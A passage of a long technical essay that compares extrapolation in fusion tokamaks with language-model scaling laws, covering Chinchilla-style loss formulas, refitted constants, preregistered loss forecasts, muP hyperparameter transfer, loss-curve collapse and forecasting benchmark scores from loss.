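Nobody can check the 3.62-second prediction until ITER runs in H-mode at its full current of 15 million amperes, which will not happen soon. Workers installed the seventh of the nine large modules that form the machine's core on 25 and 26 November 2026, and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). In 2024, ITER's management planned to start research operation in 2034 and to introduce fuel containing tritium in 2039.

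SPARC should produce evidence years earlier. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (August 2026), Shankland wrote for CFS that operation would begin "in coming months" and that power would rise step by step. Forecasts of SPARC's energy confinement time in H-mode differ enough for a measurement to distinguish between them. IPB98(y,2) gives 0.77 seconds, the three-predictor formula of Butt and colleagues gives 0.68, and a formula fitted only to metal-walled machines gives 0.52.

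But SPARC's size lies between those of ASDEX Upgrade and JET, well inside the existing range. Its magnetic field of 12.2 tesla is unusual, as is the large current that this field allows in a small machine. Its results will therefore test the exponents on current and field, and the penalty for metal walls, much more directly than the exponent on size. The company may also reach its first goal, producing more fusion power than heating power, in L-mode with the magnets at full strength. That would be a milestone for fusion but would not test the H-mode formula.

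## Predicting the training loss of large language models

AI developers are better placed than fusion physicists to test an extrapolation. They can train hundreds of small models of their own design before a large run, and check their forecast of its training loss as soon as the run ends.

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

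L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. E is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find all five constants (E, A, B, α and β) by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

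A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to choose between a larger network and more text, because C is roughly 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a formula in N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(1−a)

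where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Along this path L − E is itself a power law in compute, with exponent −αβ/(α + β).

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so with 100 times the compute, the best model has 29 times the parameters but trains on only 3.5 times the tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens and estimated the exponent at about 0.5.

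DeepMind tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. It was more than four times the size of any model in the fit. One comparison can't establish an exponent of 0.5, but it was strong evidence that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

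*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises how researchers later explained the disagreement. Porian and colleagues (2024) traced it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, how long it warmed up the learning rate, and its failure to tune training settings separately at each scale. Pearce and Song (2024) showed that small-scale experiments had led the major studies to different results.

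Parameter counting matters because a language model contains a table, called the embedding, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a small network 512 numbers wide and eight layers deep has about 25 million parameters in the table and another 25 million in the rest of the network. In a network 4,096 wide and 32 layers deep, the table is only 3 per cent of the total. The parameter count therefore rises 131-fold from the small network to the large one if the table is included, but 256-fold if it is not, so leaving the table out makes the best size appear to grow too fast.

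Warm-up is the opening stage of a run, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises gradually. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a large share of a short run. A big network gets only a short run on a small budget, so a long warm-up worsens its results there but hardly affects them on a large budget. This also exaggerates how fast the best network size grows with the budget. Poor tuning distorts the trend because badly chosen settings harm small networks more than large ones.

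An engineer would call these scale effects. They were strong in the small experiments and faded as the experiments grew, as surface tension does in larger models of a spillway. Kaplan's exponent therefore reflected both the effect of size and the fading of these scale effects.

Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law in their small experiments. This is consistent with Pearce and Song's work, since a law can fit well under two ways of counting parameters but have a different exponent under each.

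### Two sets of constants for the same data

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, one of which was fitting the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a published graph. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. Their constants differed considerably from the published ones.

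| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a, the exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original constants were inconsistent with Chinchilla itself, which had used 20 tokens per parameter. One of its lead authors confirmed that the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The same fault produced a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculate it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

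The two fits nevertheless agree well where there were plenty of data. The next table applies both to models with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.79 | 1.88 |
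| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

By the refitted constants, closing the gap of 0.05 nats at 70 billion parameters, from a loss of 1.97 to 1.92, would take about ten times the compute. The disagreement is worse at a trillion parameters, where the original constants predict a loss of 1.79. That is below the refitted floor, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would achieve that loss.

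A small percentage error in predicted loss is therefore less impressive than it looks. According to the refit, raising compute almost 5,000-fold, from the first row to the third, lowers the loss by only 22 per cent. At a loss of 2, a 5 per cent error is 0.1 nats, twice the 0.05-nat gap that corresponded to a factor of ten.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, but this assumes that the formula is right. Kaplan's formula had no E, so the loss it forecasts falls towards zero as size and data increase, which is impossible for real text. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) treats the bend in Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute as evidence that scaling is even less efficient than Kaplan's power law implied. But a floor such as E produces such a bend by itself, so the bend may partly reflect the unpredictability of text rather than a failing of the models.

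### Forecasts made before the run

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most 1/10,000 as much compute, according to the company's 2023 technical report on the model. It fitted a power law plus a constant, L = a·C^b + c, and made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. It called the forecast highly accurate and showed the result on a graph, but disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast.

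Marin, an open research project, has published a test that outsiders can examine. Its Delphi models follow one recipe, with compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the team registered a forecast in advance for the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast extrapolated about 300-fold in compute, and the resulting loss was within 0.2 per cent of it. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, an error of that size corresponds to a difference of only 10 to 15 per cent in compute.

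Marin then tried a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The finished model reportedly reached a lower loss, which still counts as an error in the forecast.

Both runs were small by industry standards. Forethought estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 200 times as many as either run. No frontier developer seems to have publicly predicted the loss of its largest model in advance in 2025 or 2026 and then reported the result, and developers have more reason to publicise accurate predictions than failed ones.

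The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same kind of law to models trained on particle-physics data, then trained five more with up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit. All five losses were within 0.66 per cent of the forecast.

Some much shorter extrapolations have been less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the five smallest models in Pythia, a public family of language models, and extrapolated to three larger ones. The smaller models had up to 1.4 billion parameters and the larger ones up to 12 billion. A pure power law underestimated the largest model's loss by 0.50 nats. Adding a constant floor reduced the average error from 22 per cent to 6 per cent for one version of the training text and 10 per cent for another.

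| Forecast | Extrapolation distance | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | at least 10,000 in compute | small, but OpenAI gave no figure |
| Delphi, largest run | 333 in compute | 0.2 per cent |
| Particle physics, five models | up to 113 in compute | at most 0.66 per cent |
| Pythia, with a floor | up to 9 in parameters | 6 and 10 per cent on average |

Extrapolation distance doesn't explain these differences. The Pythia test measured loss on LAMBADA, a task in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. This loss is further from the training objective than the loss on ordinary text, and it has its own lower limit.

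Each successful forecast kept to one recipe, one data distribution and one metric. A recipe fixes the network design and training method, and includes rules for changing settings such as the learning rate with size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) states that any fit depends on the network design, the data and the recipe, which all affect the fitted constants. If a developer changes one of them between the small runs and the large one, the old constants may not apply. The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also change with the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

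Delphi has an advantage over the tokamak database because it keeps everything constant, but this also limits how widely its result applies. The 0.2 per cent figure is for Marin's recipe, and a laboratory that improves its data and network design with every generation has to establish a new law each time.

### Equally good fits with different floors

The choice of formula and fitting method mattered even for Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 of the smaller runs to forecast seven larger ones. The standard Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own forecast had missed by 0.018. A neural network trained to make predictions from tables missed by 0.009 when it corrected the Chinchilla formula's errors instead of forecasting the loss directly. But that comparison was made after the results were known. The network's error also grew with scale, from about 0.005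 nats at 10²¹ operations to 0.032 at 10²³.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, investigated how tightly data from training runs constrain a scaling law's predictions. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of runs, one of them from the Delphi team. Then they searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well, and extrapolated the fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data. For a given target loss, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed in the compute required by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

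Part of that range arises because the usual procedure doesn't find the best fit. The quantity it tries to minimise ended up 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible value, which leaves room for many other fits. But a better search doesn't remove the problem. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were within 1 per cent of the best one but differed from each other by a factor of 75. Their range isn't a confidence interval, because it includes every fit that passes the test, however unlikely. It does show that a single best fit can give a false impression of certainty.

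Much of the difficulty in extrapolating training loss comes from estimating the irreducible loss, the floor that loss approaches as scale increases. When all the measured models are far above the floor, a low floor with a slowly falling power law looks almost the same as a high floor with a steeper one. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) calls irreducible loss "fundamentally difficult" to estimate and suggests that errors in the estimate explain why its own forecasts fail beyond a factor of 20.

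Lourie and colleagues found that very small models could be used to forecast a larger model's loss accurately, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. They fitted the formula to networks with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million, eight times the size of the largest fitted network. The number of tokens grew in step, so compute rose roughly 64-fold. No law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. A law appeared with 64 combinations, and its forecast was accurate with 256.

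They then repeated the fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, where they depended mostly on the estimated floor, which varied greatly between samples. More tuning makes each point more accurate, but locating the floor still requires measurements close enough to it.

How the floor is fitted can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two network designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they rescale the signals passing through each layer. When each design had its own fitted floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested, but when both had to share a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favoured pre-norm because it did better at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune. That is a sensible way to choose, but it leaves open which design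 would be better at a very large scale.

### Unbalanced models and repeated text

The Chinchilla formula adds the effects of size and data as if they were independent, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They added one exponent, k:

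L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. The best split for a given budget has the same algebraic form as before, because raising the bracket to a positive power doesn't change where it is smallest. The fitted constants change, however, and Videau and colleagues calculate that the two formulas' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100 at frontier scale.

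They compared the formulas on two large sets of runs, holding out some runs within the fitted range and others beyond it. These are the average percentage errors in loss.

| Held-out runs | Farseer data, Chinchilla | Farseer data, with k | SK-Grid data, Chinchilla | SK-Grid data, with k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger networks | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
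| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the range in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

Within the range, the Chinchilla formula accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in both sets. From that figure alone, a researcher would not expect the 5 per cent error in SK-Grid at about ten times the largest compute in that range. The new formula is much more accurate there, but hardly better for the most distant Farseer runs. The evidence for both comparisons is limited, with three runs in SK-Grid and seven in Farseer.

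The errors are largest for models trained on far too many or far too few tokens for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues had already left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Delphi's forecast covered only compute-optimal models, which may help explain why it succeeded over a much longer extrapolation.

Most published scaling laws were fitted to runs that used each token once, so the number of tokens seen during training equaled the number of distinct tokens. The data therefore can't separate the effects of the two, a problem physicists also have with current and radius in tokamaks. When developers run short of text and repeat it, a formula fitted to such runs predicts the same benefit from the tenth reading of a page as from a new page.

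Bryant and Liu separate the two quantities. With D now meaning distinct tokens and T all tokens seen, including repeats, they write

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of an untrained model that gives every token equal probability, which is 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. The factor h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀, whereas in the Chinchilla formula the loss becomes infinite as the amount of data approaches zero. The last term in h represents overfitting, in which a network memorises its training text and does worse on new text. That term grows with N, so for a fixed body of text there is a best network size, beyond which more parameters raise the loss even with unlimited compute, while in the Chinchilla formula a larger network always lowers it.

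They saw this happen on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, where the best network for 60,000 images had about 250,000 parameters. For language, they tested the formulas by fitting them to the cheaper runs and predicting the loss of the most expensive ones. The Chinchilla formula's typical error was about 2 per cent on Hoffmann's own data but nearly 10 per cent on runs that trained on the same text more than once. Bryant and Liu's formula had the smallest error in 16 of 18 tests across several kinds of data, typically two thirds of the best rival's error.

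Their formula has eight free constants, and how strongly a network overfits depends on the training method, so a value of the constant c fitted to one recipe may not suit another. For a developer who must reuse text, it still improves on the Chinchilla formula because it includes the change of regime. To fit it, the developer needs small runs that repeat text enough for overfitting to show.

### Why the loss should follow a power law

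Several theories explain how a power law could arise, and Zhao and Ren work through two of them.

One theory is geometrical. It treats each input as a point in a d-dimensional space, which the network divides into a number of cells proportional to N, with a simple approximation in each. The width of a cell then falls as N^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions, halving the width takes 1,024 times as many cells. The error falls at least as fast as N^(−s/d), where s measures how smooth the target function is, and for some kinds of loss the exponent doubles. This explains why exponents are small when data are complicated. But d and s are hard to measure for text, and the calculation gives an upper limit on the error of an ideal approximation rather than a forecast of what training will achieve.

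In the other theory, the loss that falls with more data comes from patterns too rare for the model to have met. The pattern of rank r, counting from the most common, occurs with a frequency proportional to r^(−z), and not knowing it adds a loss proportional to r^(−w). After D examples, a model has probably met every pattern whose expected number of occurrences is above one, up to a rank proportional to D^(1/z). The rarer patterns together add a loss proportional to D^(−(w−1)/z). With z = 1.1 and w = 1.4, the exponent is 0.36, close to the refitted β of 0.3658. Many other pairs of z and w give the same exponent, so the match is no evidence for the theory.

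IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a mathematical model with a similar structure. The strengths of the independent patterns of variation in the data fall as a power law, so the loss does too. In this model, increasing parameters and data in proportion works best, which matches what Hoffmann and colleagues found.

Of these theories, the one about rare features is the most informative about where the power law ends. If the list of patterns is finite, the power law stops once the model has seen the rarest of them, and the remaining loss then falls exponentially. For example, if the rarest useful pattern occurred once in a trillion tokens, the change would come at around a trillion tokens, and a power-law forecast beyond that point would be too pessimistic. But nobody has a list of the useful patterns in human text, so the theory can't be used to calculate where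 the change would actually come.

The theories also begin with assumptions that a developer would need to check at the target scale. The rarity theory and the institute's model derive the power law in the loss from one they assume in the data, and the geometrical theory assumes that d and s stay the same as the network resolves finer detail. Unlike with Prandtl's argument for pipes, there is no reason to expect these assumptions to become more accurate with scale, or to think that text follows a power law more closely at rarer patterns.

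None of the three theories predicts E, the floor on the loss. They describe how the loss above that floor shrinks. E depends on how unpredictable the text is, and researchers estimate it from the same runs they use to fit the exponents.

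## Tuning large networks on small ones: the nearest thing AI has to similarity

A forecast of training loss assumes that the developer will train the large network well. Training it well depends on choosing good hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. These include the learning rate, the spread of the random initial weights, the batch size (how much text the network processes between adjustments to its weights) and the weight decay (how strongly each adjustment shrinks the weights towards zero). Nobody can afford to try hundreds of combinations on the largest network, so developers tune a small one and carry the settings over.

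An engineer would ask which numbers must match between the two networks for tuning on the small one to work. The networks differ in size and loss, so the candidates are ratios that describe the training, such as how much one adjustment changes a layer's output relative to the output's size. If those ratios are the same in both networks, a simple rule should relate their best settings.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

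A network's width, n, is the number of values each layer passes to the next. With the standard settings of common software, the best learning rate changes with width. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, or even made training diverge.

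The cause is that the initial weights and the changes made in training contribute sums that grow at different rates. Each output of a hidden layer (one between the input and output layers) is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Training adjusts the weights to push the output in a particular direction, so the changes tend to add up, and their sum grows as n.

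Suppose the inputs have a size of about 1 and the developer uses Adam, a common optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. The table shows what happens to one hidden layer as its width grows from 256 to 4,096.

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same learning rate | Width 4,096, rescaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical initial weight, 1/√n | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
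| Initial output, √n × weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Change in output after one step, n × learning rate | 0.256 | 4.1 | 0.256 |

With the old learning rate, a single step changes the output by four times its original size. Dividing the rate by 16 restores the original effect.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this reasoning to every kind of layer. For a 16-fold increase in width with Adam, the rules are:

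| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |
| Output | divided by 256 | divided by 16 |

The learning rate for the embedding, a language model's input layer, stays the same because the embedding involves no sum over the width. Lowering the rate for the whole network would leave the embedding hardly learning. The output layer needs smaller initial weights because adjustments to earlier layers line up with those weights, and that effect would otherwise grow with width. The rules also depend on the optimiser. For one version of Muon, a newer optimiser, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) divides the hidden layers' rate by the square root of the increase in width, which is 4 here instead of 16.

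### From width to depth and training length

Yang and colleagues tested μP on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They tuned the settings on a network of width 256 with 40 million parameters, which took 7 per cent as much compute as the large training run. With those settings, the large network reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 when they retrained it with OpenAI's original settings. The two large networks also differed in numerical precision and, by mistake, in how they handled word positions, so the improvement may not be due to μP alone. The result for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, is stronger evidence. Settings copied from a 13-million-parameter network under the standard rules made BERT-large's training diverge, while settings copied under μP beat the published ones.

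The theory covered only width. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that most settings also carried over, within limits, to other depths, batch sizes and training lengths, but weight decay did not. Later work has needed extra rules for all of these.

In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP transferred well across width but not to a much deeper network, though that test also used a different set of images. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide each layer's contribution by a number proportional to the network's depth. Compared with μP, this saved 12 per cent of the compute for a network of the best shape and 34 per cent for one with 179 layers. They found that dividing in proportion to the square root of depth did worse. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that both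 methods transferred, and could not trace the disagreement to the extra normalisation in their networks.

*Batch size and training length.* Mlodozeniec and colleagues raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They found that, at a fixed batch size, the best rate falls with the square root of training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses the cube root instead. For a run 100 times as long, the first rule divides the rate by 10 and the second by 4.6.

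Using all their rules together, Mlodozeniec and colleagues transferred settings to a run with more than 400 times the compute. They also tried tuning each type of layer separately. With uniform settings instead, the small network needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss, but the large one needed only 1.32 times as much. The researchers don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or large networks gain less from such tuning.

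### A rule that outlived its derivation

The hidden-layer calculation assumed that adjustments line up with the layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment in language models and found that it lasts only briefly at the start of training. After that, a wide layer needs adjustments as large, relative to its weights, as a narrow layer's, and μP's lower learning rate would make them too small.

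Weight decay can correct this. If the developer divides the learning rate by 16 and multiplies the weight decay by 16, the weights settle at a sixteenth of their former size, and each adjustment is the same fraction of them as before. If the weight decay stays the same, the weights settle at a quarter of their former size, the relative adjustments are four times too small, and the best learning rate no longer transfers. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP acts mainly as a hidden warm-up for wide networks, and they were largely able to replace it with a stronger explicit warm-up.

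*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tests all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and standard settings. Nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Every combination lowered the hidden layers' learning rate and raised their weight decay as width increased, so this finding is compatible with that of Kosson and colleagues.

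The alignment assumption fails for most of a training run, so the case for μP rests more on its record than on its theory. That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because large networks may be easier to tune than small ones. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 8 per cent in networks with 4 million parameters to 28 per cent in those with 134 million. If many settings work well in the large network, many rules for transferring settings from a small one will appear to work.

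### Making small networks fail like large ones

Large networks sometimes diverge with settings that work in small ones. This happened in a vision model with 22 billion parameters because the attention scores, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences another, grew so large that nearly all the weight fell on a single part. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this failure in small networks by raising the learning rate. Normalising the numbers that go into the scores, the remedy used on the large model, also worked on the small ones.

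They then forecast that a network with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had diverged, and a curve fitted to smaller networks put this one above that level. They trained it, and it diverged, with a largest score close to the forecast. When they forced high scores on a network with 10 million parameters, its loss worsened at scores of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a network with no attention.

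Raising the learning rate resembles chilling the gas in a wind tunnel, since both bring a small model to conditions that normally occur only at full size. The attention score corresponds to the Reynolds number. But raising the learning rate also alters much else about training, whereas an aircraft engineer can change the Reynolds number alone. Wortsman and colleagues also knew in advance which failure they wanted to reproduce. They studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes in loss, so their success doesn't show that small networks can reproduce every failure.

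They did find a less familiar problem by following trends. The gradients, which Adam uses to adjust the weights, shrank as networks grew, until they were about as small as a constant of 10⁻⁸ in Adam's formula. The constant was a hidden variable, much like the roughness of a pipe wall. It hardly matters in small networks, but in the largest one it made the adjustments too small. Lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

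Wortsman and colleagues found that μP kept the best learning rate steady but did not make networks less sensitive to a wrong one. In their tests, larger networks were more sensitive, which seems to contradict Lourie and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the extra loss over a thousandfold range of learning rates, including very high ones. Lourie and colleagues counted good combinations of many settings and trained larger networks on more text.

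### Loss curves that collapse

A scaling law normally uses only the final loss of each network. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared whole loss curves. They trained networks with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and on records of chess games, each for its compute-optimal length. They then plotted

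ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

where x is the fraction of training completed and E is the fitted irreducible loss. Every curve must end at 1, but nothing in the definition forces them to agree earlier. They nevertheless fell on one curve. When the learning rate decreased towards the end of training, the differences between sizes were smaller than those between repeated runs of a single network with different random seeds.

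The Chinchilla formula explains why this can happen. At the compute-optimal length, the data term B/D^β is α/β times the parameter term A/N^α. Earlier in training, at fraction x, the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−β). Writing r for α/β gives

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1)

and the network's size has cancelled out. If α and β are both 0.35, the loss above the floor at the halfway point is 1.14 times its final value in every network. This derivation applies to a constant learning rate, and Qiu and colleagues use a model of the noise in training to extend it to other schedules.

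A collapse is much stronger evidence than a good fit to final losses. A power law with a floor has three adjustable constants, so it can closely fit a handful of final losses even if the networks train in different ways. After rescaling, only the floor can be adjusted, and the curves have to match throughout training. Qiu and colleagues showed this on simpler networks by replacing μP with one learning rate for all widths. The smaller networks' final losses were virtually identical to those under μP, but the curves no longer coincided.

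Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, obtained a similar collapse in language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range of compute. It required three things to match: the number of tokens per parameter, the schedule by which the learning rate changes, and

τ = B / (η·λ·D)

where B is now the number of tokens in a batch, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. The units cancel, and τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its adjustments. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in both τ and tokens per parameter, and their curves do not collapse.

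These three conditions are the closest thing AI researchers have to an engineer's list of dimensionless numbers. Bergsma and colleagues found them largely by experiment, with μP already in use, so the list may be incomplete. It still proved useful when they trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model's raw loss curve showed a problem only after 90 per cent of the run, but comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the problem began at about 60 per cent, just when the job had restarted on different hardware allocations. The cause was a numerical fault in the software. A collapse can't rule out a change of regime beyond the largest network in the comparison.

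### Tuning when text runs short

Poor tuning contributed to the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents, and it can also distort scaling laws for repeated text. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) studied training on 100 million distinct tokens. With fixed settings, the fitted law predicted that loss would reach a minimum of 3.35 nats at about 10¹⁹ operations, then rise with more compute. Much of that apparent limit came from too little weight decay. Bryant and Liu also kept their settings fixed, so their overfitting term may partly reflect poor tuning.

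Published rules for setting weight decay contradict one another, and several lower it as networks or datasets grow. Baron and colleagues tuned settings for 110 combinations of network size, amount of text and number of passes through it, then fitted power laws to the best settings. By their law, a network with four times the parameters, trained for eight times as many passes through the same text, needs about seven times the weight decay. When they fitted the laws only to runs that used less compute, the predicted settings were close to the best ones at 16 times the compute. This method is closer to Froude's treatment of friction than to similarity, because it extrapolates how the best setting changes.

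Even with good settings, the loss of a single network drifted above its forecast as compute grew, and eventually began to rise. The loss kept falling only with the averaged predictions of several separately trained networks, which brought it below 3.20 nats at 10²⁰ operations, 12 times the largest compute budget used in the fit.

### Similar training, different networks

A ship model is useful because it has the same wave-making coefficient as the ship. Yang and colleagues point out that a small network should not match the large one so closely, because there would be no reason to train the large one if both computed the same function after training. Their method needs a width beyond which the best settings stay the same but the loss keeps falling. Such widths exist, though Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

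The similarity therefore covers only how the networks train, not what they can do afterwards. Loss links the two indirectly. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that networks trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But a developer builds a larger network to reach a lower loss than any earlier one, so no smaller network with that loss exists to be tested.

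## Predicting benchmark scores from loss and compute

Most forecasts of a new model's benchmark score have two steps. The loss step predicts the model's loss from its size and data, or from its compute, usually with a formula like Chinchilla's. The score step converts that loss into a score by extending a curve fitted to smaller models beyond the losses they reached. Developers use these forecasts to plan large training runs and to choose training text. For example, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fits score curves for 14 benchmarks to compare data mixtures.

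### How an error in loss becomes an error in score

The loss is often a task loss, which measures how well the model predicts the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. The score curve is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, because a weak model can only guess and a strong one can't exceed 100 per cent:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score's floor, a + b is its ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness of the curve. For questions with four choices, b is 25 per cent and a is 75 per cent. Suppose that L₀ = 1, k = 10 and the true loss is 0.05 lower than forecast.

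| Forecast loss | Forecast score | True score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.5 | 25.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 62.5 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |

The same error in loss has about 30 times as much effect in the middle of the curve as near the floor.

A flat floor also makes the curve hard to fit. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score of 25 per cent by about 1.4 points, which is too much to distinguish 25.5 from 25.8. Models that score near the floor therefore give almost no information about where the steep part of the curve begins.

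### Forecasts that came close

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They forecast the largest model's average error rate over 17 tasks from runs that together used a twentieth of its compute. The largest model used about 24 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The forecast was within 0.05 per cent of the measured error rate for one dataset, 0.14 per cent for another and 2.9 per cent for the third, though the closest match was probably partly luck.

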